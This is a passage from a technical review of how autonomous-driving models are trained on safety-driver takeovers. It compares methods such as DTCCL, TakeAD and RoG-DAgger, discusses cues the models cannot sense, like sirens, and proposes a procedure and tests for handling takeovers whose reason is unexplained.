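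Precautionary takeovers and those based on memory are especially likely to be left out of training, because the driver acts before anyone has done anything unusual. A siren takeover may be kept if other cars pull over, since the software could classify their behaviour as unfamiliar. Even then, the model might learn the wrong response. Its reward favours speed and progress and penalises collisions, so if the recording ends before the ambulance arrives, the model can earn a high reward by driving past the stopped cars.

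*DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead filtered takeovers by outcome. The takeovers came from autonomous buses running fixed routes under the supervision of safety drivers. The researchers replayed the disengagements in simulation and kept 756 in which the planning software consistently failed. This filter would probably keep a takeover prompted by a siren only if the recording ran until the ambulance arrived.

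The group then made two kinds of variation on each remaining case. Positive examples move the bus slightly, within safe limits, or remove road users that don't affect it. Negative examples create danger, for instance by inserting a slow vehicle ahead or pushing the bus towards a collision. The network turns the original, positive and negative scenes into lists of numbers, *z*, *z*⁺ and *z*⁻, and training reduces

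−log [ *e*^(sim(*z*, *z*⁺)/τ) / ( *e*^(sim(*z*, *z*⁺)/τ) + *e*^(sim(*z*, *z*⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here sim measures how similar two lists are, and τ sets how sharply the formula separates them. The result is smallest when the original resembles the safe version and differs from the dangerous one. The model also learns to copy the driver's correction in the original and positive scenes.

Removing road users that seem irrelevant could remove a proxy for the cue the driver reacted to. Cars that have pulled over for an ambulance are out of the bus's way, so the software may delete them while still training the model to copy the driver's braking. The model would then learn to brake without the one visible sign of why the driver braked.

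The method raised the planner's overall score from 44.56 to 69.66, compared with 51.53 for direct imitation. The paper reports a 48.6% improvement, in one place over direct imitation and in another over the original planner, but its scores work out to improvements of 35% and 56% respectively.

The buses' disengagements clustered at certain places, such as difficult turns and merging points. On a fixed route, location can therefore replace some of what a driver remembers. But a planner may also learn to slow at a corner regardless of traffic. The group's test set probably wouldn't reveal this, because each of its more than 2,500 scenes came from a past disengagement. Uneventful trips past the same corner would be a better test.

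### Correcting what the model copies

Drivers often correct a mistake late and sometimes intervene when the car's plan was fine. Ren and colleagues tried to remove both problems from their 11,162 takeovers, which came from drivers and safety testers.

For each moment in the six seconds before a takeover, they assemble 134 candidate paths. These are the car's own 32 plans, three random variations of each, the path the car really took, and five versions that bring the driver's correction forward by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. If *p*(*s*) is the recorded position *s* seconds from now, the path brought forward by Δ seconds is

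*p*(*s* + Δ) − *p*(Δ)

A shifted path has the car do now what it did Δ seconds later in the recording. If the path's starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second, or its direction by more than 30 degrees, the software replaces it with a random variation of the recording.

A second network, the scorer, rates the candidates using the merged camera and lidar features. Its training rewards it for choosing the candidate closest to the recorded path, but this counts only a tenth as much in the six seconds before a takeover. For those six seconds, another term lowers the score of the recorded path relative to the alternatives:

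log(1 + *e*^(*s*_recorded − *s*_alternatives))

where *s*_alternatives is a kind of average of the other candidates' scores. If the best candidate then beats the recorded path by more than 0.1, the driving model copies that candidate. Otherwise it copies the recording. Ren and colleagues replaced about 34% of the targets in this window and retrained only the parts of the driving model that propose and select paths.

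In 587 scenes rebuilt from other takeovers, the success rate rose from 70.87% to 81.60%, compared with 75.30% for direct imitation. In a separate comparison, leaving out the random variations lowered the rate from 81.48% to 73.23%, and offering only one earlier correction instead of five lowered it to 75.25%. When the researchers dropped the 0.1 margin and the six-second limit, they replaced more of the targets before takeovers (78%), and the success rate fell by two percentage points.

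This is good evidence that correcting late responses works better than copying them, at least for hazards that cameras and lidar can detect. Correction does not solve the problem of a missing sound, because the scorer, like any model without audio, cannot distinguish a green light with a siren from one without if the camera data, lidar data and candidate paths are the same.

The candidate paths may differ in training because some come from what the driver did next. An early-braking path could reveal that a takeover was coming, and the scorer might choose the right target as a result. But the driving model would still receive only camera and lidar data, so it could not learn when that target applies.

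The extra term lowers the score of the path recorded during a siren takeover, but it does not indicate whether the driver should have braked sooner or not at all. The path the scorer chooses instead therefore depends on the rest of the data. If cars usually drove on at clear green lights, the scorer will probably choose a path straight through the junction, which removes the driver's correction. It may choose to brake earlier if earlier braking scored well in similar scenes.

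Moving the driver's correction earlier can place it before the cue that prompted it. Suppose the car is travelling at 12 metres per second and the driver brakes 1.5 seconds after the siren becomes audible. Moving the correction 2.5 seconds earlier puts the braking 30 metres farther back, one second before anyone in the car could have heard the siren. Adding microphones later would not fix this training target, because the model would still be trained to brake before there was a siren to hear.

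An earlier correction may be right for other cues. A driver who remembers a hidden driveway, or expects a child behind a parked van, could have slowed sooner because the cue (the memory or the van) was already present. A pedestrian's wave is more like the siren, since accelerating before the wave would be dangerous. If teams know when a cue appeared, they should not move the correction to before that moment.

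The researchers' test could miss needless braking. The checks they list cover valid output and collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs, so a car that stops at a green light for no reason could pass. They also tested the scorer on 15,202 frames of ordinary driving without takeovers. Over six seconds, the paths it chose were on average 1.56 metres from the human driver's, compared with 1.75 metres without the term for takeovers. A scorer that strongly favoured needless braking would probably have done worse. But they report results for the retrained driving model only on scenes taken from takeovers.

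### Building takeovers in simulation

In simulation, a team can know exactly why each takeover happened, because a program with known rules takes control. The main risk is that the program acts on information the model doesn't receive.

*TakeAD* uses PDM-Lite, the rule-based driver that Nguyen and colleagues later restricted to what their model could observe. PDM-Lite runs alongside the model and takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or its steering differs too much from the model's. The model first copies these takeovers and then learns from pairs of actions, much as in *CoReVLA*. It stopped improving after four rounds.

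PDM-Lite has a cue that the model lacks, the state of every traffic light. The model detects lights as objects without explicitly recognising their colour. It tended to stay still after stopping, particularly at junctions with lights, which the researchers attribute to this limitation. They added a rule that presses the accelerator for one second if the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. In a test before the takeover training, the rule raised the average share of each route completed from 77% to 91%, but lowered the infraction score, which is 1 for a faultless drive, from 0.77 to 0.67. The lower score would be expected if the car sometimes set off when it should have waited.

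Gao and colleagues applied takeover training to a vision-language-action model, which uses images and text to produce a written explanation and a driving plan. PDM-Lite takes over for 2.5 seconds when the model fails to slow behind another vehicle, when a collision is less than a second away at constant speed, or when the car is stuck in dense traffic. The software then rewrites the explanation to fit the trigger, so "Decelerate to stay behind" a vehicle might become "Stop now to avoid a collision". It applies the same warning to the second before the takeover, but gives the model no driving to copy for that second.

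In a further stage, the model tries different responses in short simulations of the takeover scenes. It loses reward for collisions and for straying from PDM-Lite's path. The supervised stage gave the best results when takeover data made up a fifth of the training samples. Results declined as that share grew and were worst with takeover data alone.

The written warnings are a particular risk when the cue is hidden from the model. PDM-Lite may stop for a vehicle that the model's single front camera cannot show. The label correctly gives the reason for the stop, but it trains the model to produce warnings about a collision risk that isn't visible in its image. The model could then produce similar warnings on an empty road, and a reviewer might take them for evidence of a real hazard. Gao and colleagues think the difference between the information available to PDM-Lite and to the model is a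 likely reason why the gains shrank in later rounds.

In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) use a program that considers only road users within the model's field of view. If a hidden road user causes a collision, they discard the frames before the takeover in which the model could not have seen that road user. They keep the frames after the takeover, which show how to recover.

| Method | What the program that takes over can use | What the model receives | Driving score | Success rate |
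|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TakeAD* | Full state of the simulation | Six cameras | 61.82 → 71.39 | 25.35% → 40.83% |
| Gao and colleagues | Full state of the simulation | One front camera | 84.79 → 89.72 | 64.84% → 73.73% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Only road users in the model's view | One front camera | 86.59 → 90.34 | 66.36% → 73.51% |

All three used Bench2Drive, and each model also received route information. Their starting models differed, so the table cannot show which method is best. Zhong and colleagues report a larger gain of 5.3 points because they compare their result with the original version of the model rather than the one they trained further.

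Their own comparisons are more informative about hidden cues. Without the restriction on the field of view, the success rate was 69.86% instead of 73.51%, a difference of eight routes out of 220. Training on takeovers by the unrestricted PDM-Lite gave only 66.66%, although PDM-Lite drives better than the restricted program. That version also used different rules for when to take over, so the difference can't all be due to hidden information.

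The frames before a takeover were valuable when the hazard was visible to the model, and leaving them all out reduced the success rate to 68.04%. This suggests that teams could also train on parts of real takeovers. If a driver brakes for a siren and the ambulance then comes into view, a team could leave out the frames before the ambulance appears and keep those where the car waits for it.

Work in simulation has not settled how to handle emergency vehicles, however. When Zhong and colleagues analysed their starting model's 73 failures, they left out five in which the model should have given way to an emergency vehicle, because the model had no rear camera. Bench2Drive averages five routes per type of situation, so the model may have failed nearly every emergency-vehicle route.

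### A procedure for unexplained takeovers

When a reviewer cannot find the reason for a takeover, the team should first look for a proxy for it in the recorded data. They should search only the data the driving model will receive, and only up to the driver's first action, because anything they find after that may just be the start of the takeover. To test for a proxy, the team can train a small model to distinguish these takeovers from similar approaches on which nobody intervened, then test it on streets that were not in its training data. If the model does better than chance, the data probably contains a proxy, and the takeovers that show it can go into training. Failing to beat chance is weaker evidence that there is no proxy, because the team may have too few examples.

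If there is no useful proxy, the company should next check whether the missing cue can become an input. Shao and colleagues distinguish gaps caused by imperfect data logging from gaps caused by the expert's knowledge. Better logging could capture the sound of a siren, and a map could supply a school's closing time. Either way, the company must record the new input during ordinary driving as well as during takeovers, so that the model also learns when to keep going.

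Driver notes are useful for sorting takeovers, but they should not be an input to the model. A note such as "siren" exists only because the driver took over, so a model could learn to brake whenever there is a note, and it would have no notes when driving alone. *Physical AI* recommends recording the purpose of each correction, because backing away from danger and showing how to complete a task teach different things. Asking an expert also seems to produce better labels. In tests reported in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), a model did better with labels an expert gave on request than with noisier threshold-based labels, although the paper's method beat its rivals with either.

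If the cue has no proxy and cannot become an input, the team should set the takeover aside for review without labelling it as a model failure or as noise. It should set aside the whole approach as well as the braking, because the seconds before the takeover may otherwise stay in the training data as an example of good driving, even though a siren was sounding. The team should keep the case available for testing and review it again whenever the sensors or inputs change.

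Setting cases aside reduces needless braking but does not teach the model to respond to the cue. In the earlier siren example, with takeovers weighted 20 times, suppose the team sets aside the siren takeovers in which no other car pulled over. At junctions where no car has pulled over, the model's rate of braking without a siren then falls from about 26% to 17%, and its rate of braking for a siren falls by the same amount.

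Each wrong decision has its own cost and needs its own test.

| Wrong decision | Cost | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the takeover as a failure when the model lacks the cue | The car brakes needlessly, and the vehicle behind may hit it. | Drive similar approaches without the cue and count the stops. |
| Discarding it as noise | The car keeps driving when an ambulance is coming. | Stage approaches with the cue, and ask drivers about a random sample of discarded takeovers. |
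| Trusting a false proxy | The car slows at hospital signs and misses ambulances elsewhere. | Test in another town, or remove the proxy from a simulated scene. |
| Moving the correction too early | The car responds before there is a reason to. | Compare the time the cue begins with the time the model responds. |
| Adding an input that exists only during takeovers | The model does well on recordings but not on the road. | Run the model in ordinary driving, where the input is absent. |
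| Setting aside too many cases | The model never improves in these situations. | Track how many cases are waiting and for how long, and have a second reviewer check a sample. |

Staged tests need a fairly large number of trials to be convincing. A car that fails to respond to 5% of sirens still has nearly a 5% chance of getting through 60 independent trials without a mistake.
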